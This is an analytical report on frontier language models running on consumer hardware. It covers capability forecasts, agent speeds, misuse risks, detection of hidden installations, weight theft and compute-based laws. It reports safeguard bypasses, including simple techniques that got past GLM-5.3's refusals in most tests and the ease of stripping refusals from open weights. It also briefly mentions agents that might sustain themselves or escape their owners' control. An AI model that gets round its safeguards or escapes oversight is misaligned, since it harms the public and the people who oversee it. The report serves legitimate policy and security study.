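Osman, who runs a company that helps customers run AI on their own hardware, predicted in 2026 that one RTX 5090 would have "GLM 5.2-class capability" by late 2027, and called that prediction conservative. The forecast is about a future, smaller model that performs as well as GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 itself takes up about 420 GB at 4.5 bits per weight, so it would need more than a dozen of these cards.

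The densing law gives a similar date, September 2027. Shrinking from 744 billion parameters to 40 billion takes 4.2 halvings, or about 15 months from GLM-5.2's release in June 2026.

On the Intelligence Index, frontier capability took two months to reach small machines. In August 2026, Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 and GLM-5.2 scored 53, a hardly meaningful difference. At 4 bits, the Qwen model takes up about 15 GB, less than half the card's memory. GLM-5.2 scored 51 at launch, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, and its later two-point gain probably came from an update to the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the grading in early August, which raised scores slightly.

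Judged by the index, the forecast has therefore come true more than a year early. The evidence is much weaker if "GLM 5.2-class" means that the small model can replace the large one in any job. The 4-bit copy on the card would probably score a few points lower, and a model with 27 billion parameters almost certainly knows fewer obscure facts than one with 744 billion. Running the 4-bit copy on PortBench would be a good check, since neither developer could have tuned its model to those questions.

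The same methods give very different dates for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Shrinking it from 2.8 trillion parameters to 40 billion takes about six halvings, which would take until late summer 2028 under the densing law. A closed model first reached Kimi's score in early September 2026, so the measured lags of 6 to 12 months would bring that score to a gaming card between March and September 2027. The 2027 estimate is more plausible for test scores, given how quickly small models caught up with GLM-5.2, but Kimi's knowledge of obscure facts may not fit on a 32 GB card at all.

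## What could a model on a small machine do?

A machine can hold a capable model and still run it too slowly for many uses. At five tokens per second, a computer generates 432,000 tokens a day. That is fast enough for conversation, since a 300-word answer takes about 80 seconds. An agent, a program in which the model completes a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser, can need far more tokens. A task that requires generating ten million tokens would take about 23 days.

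### How long an agent task takes

Ten million tokens is realistic for a demanding task. The UK's AI Security Institute allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt at a narrow cybersecurity task and 100 million for a simulated attack on a company network, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Token use is also hard to predict. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same coding task, so the owner of a slow machine may not know whether a job will take a day or a month.

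However, the model does not write most of the tokens in these totals. Each step of an agent's work is a new request that contains all the earlier text, including instructions, opened files and results. An agent that takes 100 steps averaging 100,000 tokens each is usually counted as using ten million tokens, though its text may never exceed 200,000. If the machine still has the key-value cache from the previous step, it only has to process the new text. 凤凰网's *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026) reports that cached text makes up nearly 70 percent of the tokens in an average agent request on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to about 70 model suppliers.

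The 23-day estimate is therefore too high for most tasks. We calculated the table assuming that 7 million of the ten million tokens are cached, 2.8 million are new input and 200,000 are output. The cached share is based on the OpenRouter data, and the other two figures are illustrative.

| Machine and model | Reads (tokens per second) | Writes (tokens per second) | Time for the task | Time without the cache |
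|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop streaming K3 from its drive | 0.47 | 0.33 | 76 days | 248 days |
| PC with 768 GB and two gaming cards, 2-bit K3 | 60 | 4 | 27 hours | 59 hours |
| Four Mac Studios, 2-bit K3 | 238 | 14.7 | 7 hours | 15 hours |
| One gaming card, 30-billion-parameter model | 3,400 (estimated) | 90 | 51 minutes | 85 minutes |

The speeds come from the tests and estimates in earlier sections, except for the gaming card's reading speed, which is scaled down from the result for a 4-billion-parameter model. All four machines would slow down as the text grew. The four Macs could still finish the task overnight, while the laptop would need most of a season. The gaming card is the fastest by far, but its model is much weaker than K3 and may need more attempts.

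Extra time does not always make up for a weaker model. AISI's simulated company network has about 20 computers and takes 32 steps to attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going, but in either case another week of running might not help.

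### Why data centers get more from the same weights

Reading the weights once to serve many customers uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. With a dense model and 100 customers waiting, an H100 can produce close to 100 times as much text as it would for one, and each customer hardly waits longer. The gain is somewhat smaller in practice because the GPU must also read a separate cache for each customer.

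A lone owner can share readings in this way only by running many tasks at once, and few people have hundreds of tasks ready. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that just over 10 percent of users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, manage three or more agents at the same time at some point each week.

Mixture-of-experts models make it even harder for agents to share parameter reads. K3's router picks 16 of 896 experts in each layer. If it picked them at random, ten agents writing one token each would need about 148 different experts per layer, nine times as many as one agent. The machine would save almost nothing on reading experts, and the agents would share only the parameters that every token uses. Ten agents might together write two to four times as much as one. In a data center that batches a thousand requests, the processor reads nearly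 all the experts, but each expert it reads serves about 18 tokens.

The data centers' advantage also seems to be growing. Jason Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times while its computing power grew 2.6 times.

Long prompts are slow on small machines for a different reason, which is the amount of arithmetic they require. K3 needs about 208 billion operations for each prompt token, two for every active parameter, so a prompt of 20,000 tokens takes about 4.2 quadrillion. One H100 at full speed could do that in about four seconds. A previous-generation Mac Studio, at 26 trillion operations per second, would need 160 seconds, and four of them would need 40. The four-Mac cluster actually took 84 seconds. Sharing the weights among several agents would not help, because arithmetic is already the limit. The delay affects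 agents more than chatbots, because agents keep opening new files.

### Which harms need speed

For some harms, a few answers are enough. Someone seeking advice on a weapon might want a few dozen, which even the laptop could supply within weeks. When a model runs on local hardware, its developer can't see the questions and so can't detect misuse. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that once capable models run this way, the detection of weapons-related misuse "has gone out the window", but suppliers and police can still watch for purchases of the materials and equipment an attacker needs. The attacker also needs practical skill, and a small model knows fewer obscure facts than a large one.

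Propaganda and fraud need more text, but still not very much. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) estimates that one well-documented campaign around the Brexit referendum produced 50,000 to 100,000 posts. At 50 tokens each, 100,000 posts come to 5 million tokens. The gaming card could generate them in about 15 hours, and a machine that generates five tokens per second could do it in about 12 days. An isolated machine cannot post them, so somebody has to carry the text to a connected computer and open accounts there. Both the accounts and the posting can leave traces.

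Attacks on computer networks need a connection and often have a deadline. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced a working attack against each of the six versions they tried. It had up to 48 hours per version, and computing cost about $1,000 each time.

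A small machine would probably miss that deadline. AISI estimates that GLM-5.2 costs $46 per 100 million tokens, so $1,000 buys about 2.2 billion. With the mix of tokens in the table, the four Macs would need roughly two months to process that many, and Firefox now ships updates every week. The main attraction of a private machine is secrecy, but an attacker in a hurry would do better to rent data-center accelerators or pay a company that hosts the model. Ament and colleagues report that no provider's safeguards stopped their experiments.

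Other harms grow directly with the number of copies. Puri gives mass surveillance and automated drone swarms as examples. In 2024 the evaluation organization METR analyzed whether AI agents could sustain themselves without human help, but its authors disagreed about how large a population of such agents could become. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, has since reported an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents of all kinds, if they run on cheap models. That figure is an estimate of capacity and does not address whether agents would escape their owners' control. A single isolated machine would be a poor base for such a population, since an agent on it can neither earn money online nor copy itself to another computer.

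### Evidence from small models

Puri, a researcher at RAND, studied models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on consumer hardware. Puri collected test scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach an average score of 35 percent had fallen about tenfold in a year.

Puri then estimated how much computing power a malicious campaign would need. Puri took historical cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and faked images, broke each into pieces of text, image and audio, and measured the computation needed to generate each piece on an NVIDIA V100, an old data-center chip. Puri repeated the calculation with different model sizes, message lengths and image resolutions. One V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, had enough computing power for most of the estimates, and ten V100s, which cost a few thousand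 dollars second-hand, had enough for all of them. Ordinary work such as transcribing calls for a call center needed more computing power than any of the campaigns.

This is good evidence that a lack of computing power would not stop such campaigns, but weaker evidence that they would succeed, because the simulation measured the cost of making the material and not its effect on people. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough for such campaigns. The evidence is strongest for persuasion. In one experiment Puri cites, models with only 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. For phishing, Puri relies on a test of Claude 3.5, a closed-weight model, and observes that small open models have since overtaken it in users' votes. Crime statistics help little because reports rarely identify the model that the criminals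 used.

### Evidence from larger open-weight models

For hacking, the best evidence concerns open-weight models too large for a gaming card. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The two results are compatible because they cover different models and tests. An equally skilled model that fits on one gaming card would presumably take longer to appear.

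A model on a private machine also has few working safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models, but CAISI reports similar results for the previous version, GLM-5.2, which assists with developing cyberattacks and blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than American models do. AISI notes that people who have a model's weights can often remove its refusals easily, so even strong refusals would offer limited protection.

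It is less clear how much harm has followed. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, revisits an earlier argument that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos, Anthropic's strongest hacking model in April, had leaked then. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible damage before "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws. Lambert still largely holds the earlier view, but is nervous about it and admits that "fine" may understate the turbulence ahead. One reason for calm is that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, a victim would also have to visit the attacker's website.

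Lambert's restraint seems reasonable for now, although two months without a disaster is a short time to judge by. The disclosures are ambiguous, since the same statistics include both flaws that defenders find and fix and flaws that criminals use.

### Using the delay to prepare

If capable models will reach private machines anyway, governments and companies can prepare for them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from AI systems that have already spread, as distinct from changing which systems exist or who gets them. It describes three kinds of adaptation, which can be illustrated with phishing. A company can make its staff's contact details harder to find (avoidance), train employees to recognize false messages (defense) and plant misleading documents so that stolen files are worth less (remedy).

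Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* argues that any fixed ability needs less computing power over time, so a government trying to keep a dangerous ability scarce forever would have to monitor ever smaller computers and more people. Toner therefore proposes treating the delay before an ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders know what is coming and can act. A piece in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues more bluntly that policy should prepare for a Mythos-level model on every desk.

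Adaptation works against hidden models even if no one finds them. A repaired program resists an attacker using a model on an isolated server as well as it resists one using a cloud service. Defenders can also use the best models first. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai also delayed a release in August, though for a much shorter time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work and gave chosen security partners access first.

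How long defenders have to prepare depends on the harm. If someone needs only a few answers, they can run a large model on slow hardware as soon as its weights are public, so defenders have only the open-weight lag, the time it takes for open-weight models to match the frontier. Defenders get some extra months when the harm requires a fast agent on one gaming PC, because a small model must first become as capable as the large one.

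Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix. The Firefox experiments show that publishing a fix can help attackers for a while, because it reveals where the flaw was. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and delivering them faster. A browser maker can do that within days, but a hospital or water company with old equipment may need years. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

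In biology, defense may be harder than attack. Puri observes that designing a pathogen with AI could be much easier than producing a vaccine and getting it to a whole population. Screening orders for dangerous materials and stockpiling protective equipment would help, but a few months is very little time to set up either from nothing.

Toner also warns that a new technique might suddenly give models that have already spread much stronger hacking abilities, which would eliminate the buffer. Defenders would get no warning period, since the weights would already be on machines that nobody can recall them from. Toner is also pessimistic about a period in which several dangerous abilities arrive at once, and does not offer adaptation as an answer to AI systems that escape human control.

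## What signs would a running model give, and who could see them?

A model generating text uses memory and electricity and gives off heat. Before it can run, somebody has to obtain a machine and copy the weights onto it. All of this leaves traces, but the weights' owner, the machine's owner and the government can each see different ones, and few of the traces show which model is running.

### Theft of the weights

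A developer is most likely to notice a theft while the thief is copying the file. K3's 1.56 TB download takes about 35 hours at 100 megabits per second, but only 21 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a data center. RAND (2024) considered the size of frontier models an advantage for the defender because it makes theft easier to monitor or prevent.

Developers can slow the copying of a model's weights by limiting outgoing traffic. Customers need not notice, because text takes up little space. A server writing 5,000 tokens per second for all its customers would send about 20 kilobytes per second, at about four bytes per token. If the server could send no more than that, copying out K3's weights would take about two and a half years. A real limit would have to be looser, to leave room for images and busy periods. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit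 outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its weights.

The method works less well for small models. A 15 GB file, the size of a 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, takes only 20 minutes to transfer at 100 megabits per second. The method also doesn't stop a thief inside the building, who could carry the weights out on a pocket-sized 2 TB drive. RAND, which interviewed 32 experts, therefore advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, let fewer people use those systems and set up insider-threat programs.

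RAND also defined five security levels, which the industry still uses. A developer at level 1 can stop amateurs, one at level 3 can stop organized criminals or disloyal employees, and one at level 5 can stop a state that has made the theft a top priority. In 2024 RAND considered level 5 unachievable at the time for any model connected to the internet, and thought the necessary measures might take five years to develop.

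Developers do not publish their security levels. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, estimates that most leading developers are between levels 2 and 3, and that a few may have started on level 4. This is one person's guess, but work on level 5 does seem to be at an early stage. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, by multipliercg, says that a group called the SL5 Task Force is still turning level 5 into a standard that companies could adopt. So a capable state could probably steal a closed-weight model today, and the developer might not find out.

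Known leaks are weak evidence of how often models are leaked or stolen, because a thief who wanted to use a model privately would have no reason to post it online. RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Both became known because copies appeared online.

After the theft, the developer gets no signal from the model. Someone at the company would have to come across the model's output and recognize it. Li's comparison of wrong answers might help them recognize it, but only if the company can query the suspected copy, which it cannot do if the copy runs on an isolated machine.

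Someone can also take the ideas behind a model instead of its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that these ideas can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so a limit on traffic would not stop such leaks. The thief would still have to train a new model.

None of these protections applies to K3 or any other open-weight model. RAND sees no value in securing individual copies of a model once its weights are public.

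### What the owner of a phone or car would notice

A phone running the largest model it can hold would have to close most other apps, and it would soon feel warm. Drawing 5 W, it would drain a typical battery of about 19 watt-hours in less than four hours. The owner would notice something was wrong, though a demanding game or a faulty app can cause the same symptoms. A model with 4 billion parameters that answered a few questions a day would be much easier to miss, but it would be far less capable than a frontier model.

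Drivers cannot normally see how much memory a car's computer is using, so they would have to rely on indirect signs such as battery drain. A model running on a computer like the Jetson Thor could draw up to 130 W. That is less than 1 percent of what an electric car uses on the highway, so the driver would not notice it while driving. At that rate, a parked car would use about 3 kWh a day, or 5 percent of a 60 kWh battery, and the owner might notice the lost range.

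In a car, memory would be a bigger problem than power. So little memory is free that a large model would either fail to load or disrupt the car's own software. The manufacturer is more likely than the owner to discover the cause, because it knows what software the car should contain and can often check remotely.

### Why a server owner might miss it

K3's official download would take up about two thirds of the 2.3 TB of memory in the ordinary server described earlier. An administrator who looked at a graph of memory use could hardly miss that. But if the server is otherwise idle, the model doesn't slow anyone's work, so nobody has a reason to look. The two processors draw 640 W at full load, which costs about $2.30 a day at 15 cents per kWh. In a company with hundreds of servers, that amount would be hard to notice in the electricity bill.

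Full memory also doesn't prove that a language model is running, since large databases fill memory too, sometimes for months. The administrator has to find out which program is using it, which takes a few minutes on a well-managed server. Many companies also have software that raises an alarm when an unknown program starts. An employee or intruder running a model is therefore most likely to go unnoticed on a machine its owner no longer pays attention to.

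A server with eight accelerators gets more attention because it is expensive. K3 would take up two thirds of the accelerators' memory on a DGX B300, so the next person who wanted to run a large model there would probably complain. But if the server's regular job is to run K3, an additional user would not increase memory use, and the owner would have to check the records of who sent requests to find the extra user.

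Network traffic is a good sign that someone has copied a model onto a machine, but a poor sign that the model is running. Ziskind's four Macs, generating text nonstop at 14.7 tokens per second, would produce about 5 MB a day, no more than a photo or two. The model's weights are about 300,000 times larger, at 1.56 TB. An internet provider could notice a download of that size, but some 220 hours of high-resolution video would use as much data, and downloading an open-weight model is legal.

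### How outsiders find a giant data center

Governments have more tools than private owners, but most of those tools are suited to very large installations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* calls computing power "detectable" because large-scale AI development needs a lot of physical equipment, often in large data centers. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy and hide.

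Outsiders can learn a lot about such a site without going inside, as Epoch AI has shown. It finds candidates through company announcements, news, social media and building permits, then studies satellite images and sometimes drone or thermal images. For Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI data center in Memphis, Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that the visible cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of computing hardware and the gas turbines about 900 MW. Both figures fit what the company had told investors about its expansion.

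The method also works in other countries. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a site in Inner Mongolia where the Chinese company Huawei uses its own chips, and estimates that the site has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

Electricity records can also help. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests that countries could check each other's compliance with AI agreements by comparing a country's list of declared data centers with information about its power grid. A large load with no declared site nearby would be suspicious. But governments regard detailed grid maps as sensitive, and even precise power data from inside a data center does not reliably show what its computers are doing.

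### Two kilowatts and a thousand megawatts

Colossus 2, until recently the largest AI data center by power, now ranks second in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), behind a site in New Carlisle that Amazon and Anthropic use. The table compares both sites with machines that can run K3.

| Installation | Power | Comparable load | Number needed to match New Carlisle |
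|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary server, two processors | about 1 kW (estimated) | a microwave oven | 1,000,000 |
| Four Mac Studios | up to 1.9 kW | a large space heater | 540,000 |
| Server with eight accelerators (DGX B300) | about 14 kW | two home chargers for electric cars | 74,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | more than San Diego's average use | 1.1 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | more than San Diego's average use | 1 |

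Satellite images cannot reveal the three small installations because they need no new building, gas turbines or rows of cooling units on the roof. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, but even 14 kW is only about what a furnace supplies to a house on a cold day, so the building would just look heated on a thermal image.

Small installations also use less power than the margin of error in Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch says its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true power about 80 percent of the time. New Carlisle could therefore easily be using 300 MW less than estimated, enough to power about 21,000 eight-accelerator servers. Epoch generally includes only sites planned for at least 100 MW, or about 7,000 such servers, and warns that smaller ones are harder to find.

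An electricity company can look more closely because it meters each address. An eight-accelerator server running all day would use about 336 kWh, more than ten times what an average American household uses. That would stand out in a house but not in a large office building. Four Macs would use at most 46 kWh a day, about as much as charging an electric car. The meter wouldn't show what the electricity was for in either case.

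### Purchases, inspections and people

Sales records can reveal large purchases of AI chips, since few companies make them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Inspectors would check the location and ownership of a random sample.

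Sampling works much better against large violations than small ones. If inspectors check 1 percent of all chips, the chance that they pick at least one of *n* missing chips is:

*chance of detection = 1 − 0.99ⁿ*

The chance of detection is over 99.99 percent if 1,000 chips are missing, but less than 8 percent if only the eight in a single server are. Baker and colleagues suggest that buyers of small quantities could be exempt, and expect chips already in use to be a challenge because nobody has tracked them from the start.

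Records of AI chips would also miss two of the machines in the table. The Macs are consumer products, and the ordinary server contains no accelerator. A dealer might remember a customer who bought four Macs with 512 GB each, but film studios and research groups have reasons to buy them too. Governments could extend the records to such machines, at the cost of monitoring many people who have nothing to do with AI. (Rules that require registration usually start at a much higher level of computing power.)

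An inspector can tell whether a machine is running a model by examining it, but first has to know which building to visit. For a small installation, that information will usually come from someone such as a colleague or a disgruntled partner. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblowers valuable because large AI projects involve so many people. They counted 287 contributors in the credits for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for an early Gemini model. Running a finished model takes far fewer people. Ziskind's demonstration of K3 needed one person who knew how to connect four computers.

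### Undeclared data centers and scattered chips

Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic about detecting large undeclared data centers. They describe six ways to check compliance: security features in the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure power and other physical signals, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Each could in principle detect violations even if the others failed. The three that depend on people could start soon, but the technical ones need much more development.

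They treat satellite images and inspections only as supplements, because a determined state could build a data center underground or under water. But hiding it that way would create other risks for the state. For example, few companies have built data centers under water, and their employees could reveal the project.

Scattered chips are harder to find. A state could divide a large project among many sites, each too small to be noticed from above. Tracking chips and encouraging whistleblowers could still work, since the project as a whole would need thousands of chips and many people. Baker and colleagues concede that networks of thousands of consumer devices would undermine the technical methods, which focus on AI chips. Detection would then depend on how many people knew about the project.

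These conclusions apply to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. A single server running K3 is far below that scale, and Baker and colleagues say that most of their methods would probably not be reliable for it. Too few people would know about the server, and its power use would be within the sensors' margin of error. Chip features and traffic recorders might still work if the weights were encrypted so that only approved chips could read them. Encryption could protect a closed-weight model whose developer had never lost a copy, but it is too late for K3 because anyone can download its unencrypted weights.

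Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous even when run at small scale. They also see an advantage in leaving small computers unchecked, because governments would have to intrude on consumer hardware to check them. That is a reasonable choice for an international agreement, but it means even a complete version of their system could miss a K3 server in an office.

Small installations are also hard to rule out because, as Harack and colleagues point out, proving that something is *not* happening often requires searching every place where it could happen. A country has a manageable number of sites that could hold 100 MW of computers, but a server could be in almost any building.

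### Drones and other mobile devices

Harack and colleagues believe that countries could check compliance with rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. They are much more pessimistic about checking mobile devices with AI, especially weapons. They chose weapons as their main example to study the hardest case, so civilian robots and cars should be easier to check.

The main obstacle to inspection is political. To learn what a military drone can do, an inspector has to examine its computer, sensors and software. Almost any detail could help an enemy design a defense against the drone, so even a government that is following the rules may refuse the inspection. Inspecting a data center usually reveals less, and the owner can keep the data center apart from sensitive military equipment.

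One possible check is to show that the device lacks the hardware for a forbidden task. This would be useful for large language models, because a drone with 8 GB of memory cannot hold K3, whatever software its owner installs. The drone could still send questions to a larger computer over a radio connection. The owner of a weapon may also want to keep the amount of memory in it secret.

Checking which model is inside is harder, because the owner can replace it with a software update after the inspector leaves. Harack and colleagues discuss hardware that would let an inspector confirm later that the model was still the same, without being able to read it. They estimate that such a system might take several years to build, if it is possible at all, and nobody is known to have built one.

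Alternatively, the device could record what it does and let inspectors examine the records later, perhaps years after a conflict. The device could send out a short code computed from each record as it was made. The code would not reveal the contents, but it would no longer match if the owner later changed the record. This approach needs less new technology, although a drone on a long mission might run out of storage. Human inspectors would still learn details of military operations unrelated to AI, and other countries might be unwilling to wait years to find out whether a weapon had followed the rules.

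## What do rules based on computing power count?

A law can require people to report things that no inspector would find. Several AI laws use computing power to decide who has to report, but they count the arithmetic used to train a model, and they place the duty on the company that trained it. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication. The European threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations.

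### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones. Under *Article 51*, a model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The European Commission can also add a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold as technology improves. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission explains that the threshold should capture models at least as capable as the most advanced so far, which only a handful of companies were then developing.

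The duties fall on providers, the companies that put models on the market. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider of a model with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

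According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as well as the main training run. Inference therefore counts when a developer uses the output to train a model, but not when someone just runs a finished one.

Someone who changes a model can become the provider of a new one. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission generally presumes this if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. Quantizing K3 takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who compresses it to fit an office server almost certainly does not become the provider of a new model.

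### Three American states

California's threshold is ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, repeat this definition almost word for word. Both take effect on January 1, 2027. (An earlier version of New York's law is still in circulation. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the final one in March 2026.)

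All three laws bind "frontier developers", meaning whoever trained such a model or started to. These developers must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that only Illinois requires these larger developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028.

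Someone who only runs a copy of a model is not a frontier developer. Running it privately also doesn't count as "deploying" it, because the laws use that word for making a model available to others. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to "operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement lists the company's names, offices, main owners and contact persons, not the machines that hold the model.

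New York's law probably doesn't penalize a hobbyist for running a downloaded copy of a frontier model, although one sentence, taken alone, might. That sentence allows a fine of $1,000 a day for "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" in the state without a statement on file. But the same section requires the statement only from large developers, and the law does not define "large frontier model", so the sentence is probably badly drafted.

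The laws also do little to alert governments to stolen weights. In all three states, a theft is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer would not have to report a theft if the thief used the weights quietly and no one was hurt.

### Would anyone have to report a running copy?

None of these compute thresholds requires cloud companies or machine owners to report inference. The AI Act has separate duties for organizations that use AI in high-risk areas such as hiring, but those duties depend on what the system does and apply regardless of the computer it runs on.

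From October 2023 to January 2025, US Executive Order 14110 required reporting of computing clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had very fast internal links (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). That is the speed of about 100,000 H100s, so the rule covered only giant data centers.

Lawmakers could not fix the problem by counting inference toward the existing thresholds. K3 takes about 208 billion operations per token, so a slow machine that writes five tokens per second (432,000 a day) would reach the European threshold after:

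*10²⁵ ÷ (432,000 × 2.08 × 10¹¹) ≈ 111 million days, or about 300,000 years*

The slow machine would take three million years to reach the American threshold. In a year, it does only as much arithmetic as one H100 can do in about nine hours at full speed. A much lower threshold would not help either, because one low enough to cover the slow machine would also cover almost everyone else.

K3 may not be a frontier model under the American laws. The usual estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. By this estimate, K3 passed the European threshold if Moonshot trained it on more than 16 trillion tokens, which is plausible for a model of its size. It would have needed 160 trillion to pass the American one. Rahman thinks developers have been unable to collect even tens of trillions of unique tokens from the open web. Reinforcement learning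 adds compute and could put K3 over the American threshold. But the strongest kind of model anyone can download quite possibly falls outside all three state laws, in which case even its developer has no duties under them.

### MIRI's proposed register of chips

A government could register hardware instead of models. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist today.

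To enforce these limits, governments would bring every cluster of AI chips faster than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. *Article II* of the draft treaty sets the speed of one H100 at 990 trillion FLOP per second, which makes the threshold 15,840 trillion, and also states the threshold in the unit that US export rules use. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections to each other or work together on a task. Large data centers could keep their current locations and owners, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data center and use them remotely.

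MIRI chose a limit of 16 for two reasons, according to the notes on the draft on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. First, 16 H100s running at half their maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with unregistered chips could do small training runs, but a forbidden run would be impractical. Second, the limit spares hobbyists, since 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025 and nobody would exceed the limit by accident.

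The last reason is that small clusters are hard to find. According to the notes, clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to locate and clusters of 10,000 probably are too, but it is unclear how easy clusters of 1,000 would be, and those below 100 are likely to be hard to find. MIRI admits that even a limit of 16 chips would be challenging to enforce and might later have to come down to 8.

These reasons are nearly all about training. The treaty would let people keep running existing models, and Scher and colleagues write that controls on inference "would require more invasive measures". They propose stopping training before anyone creates a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running. If such a model already existed, they say, governments would have to control inference as well. This position is coherent, but it means the treaty would not try to find existing copies of models like K3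 on small machines.

### Speed and memory

A limit on speed suits training, but a machine that runs a model for one person mainly needs memory. Four Mac Studios of the type that ran K3 have 2,048 GB of memory, 1.6 times the 1,280 GB in 16 H100s. Each Mac performs about 26 trillion operations per second, so the four together perform about 104 trillion, which is 0.7 percent of MIRI's limit and about a tenth of the speed of one H100. The new Macs are faster, but even if they were ten times as fast, four of them would stay below 7 percent of the limit. The treaty would also have governments make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of chips faster than one H100, and no Mac is close to that speed.

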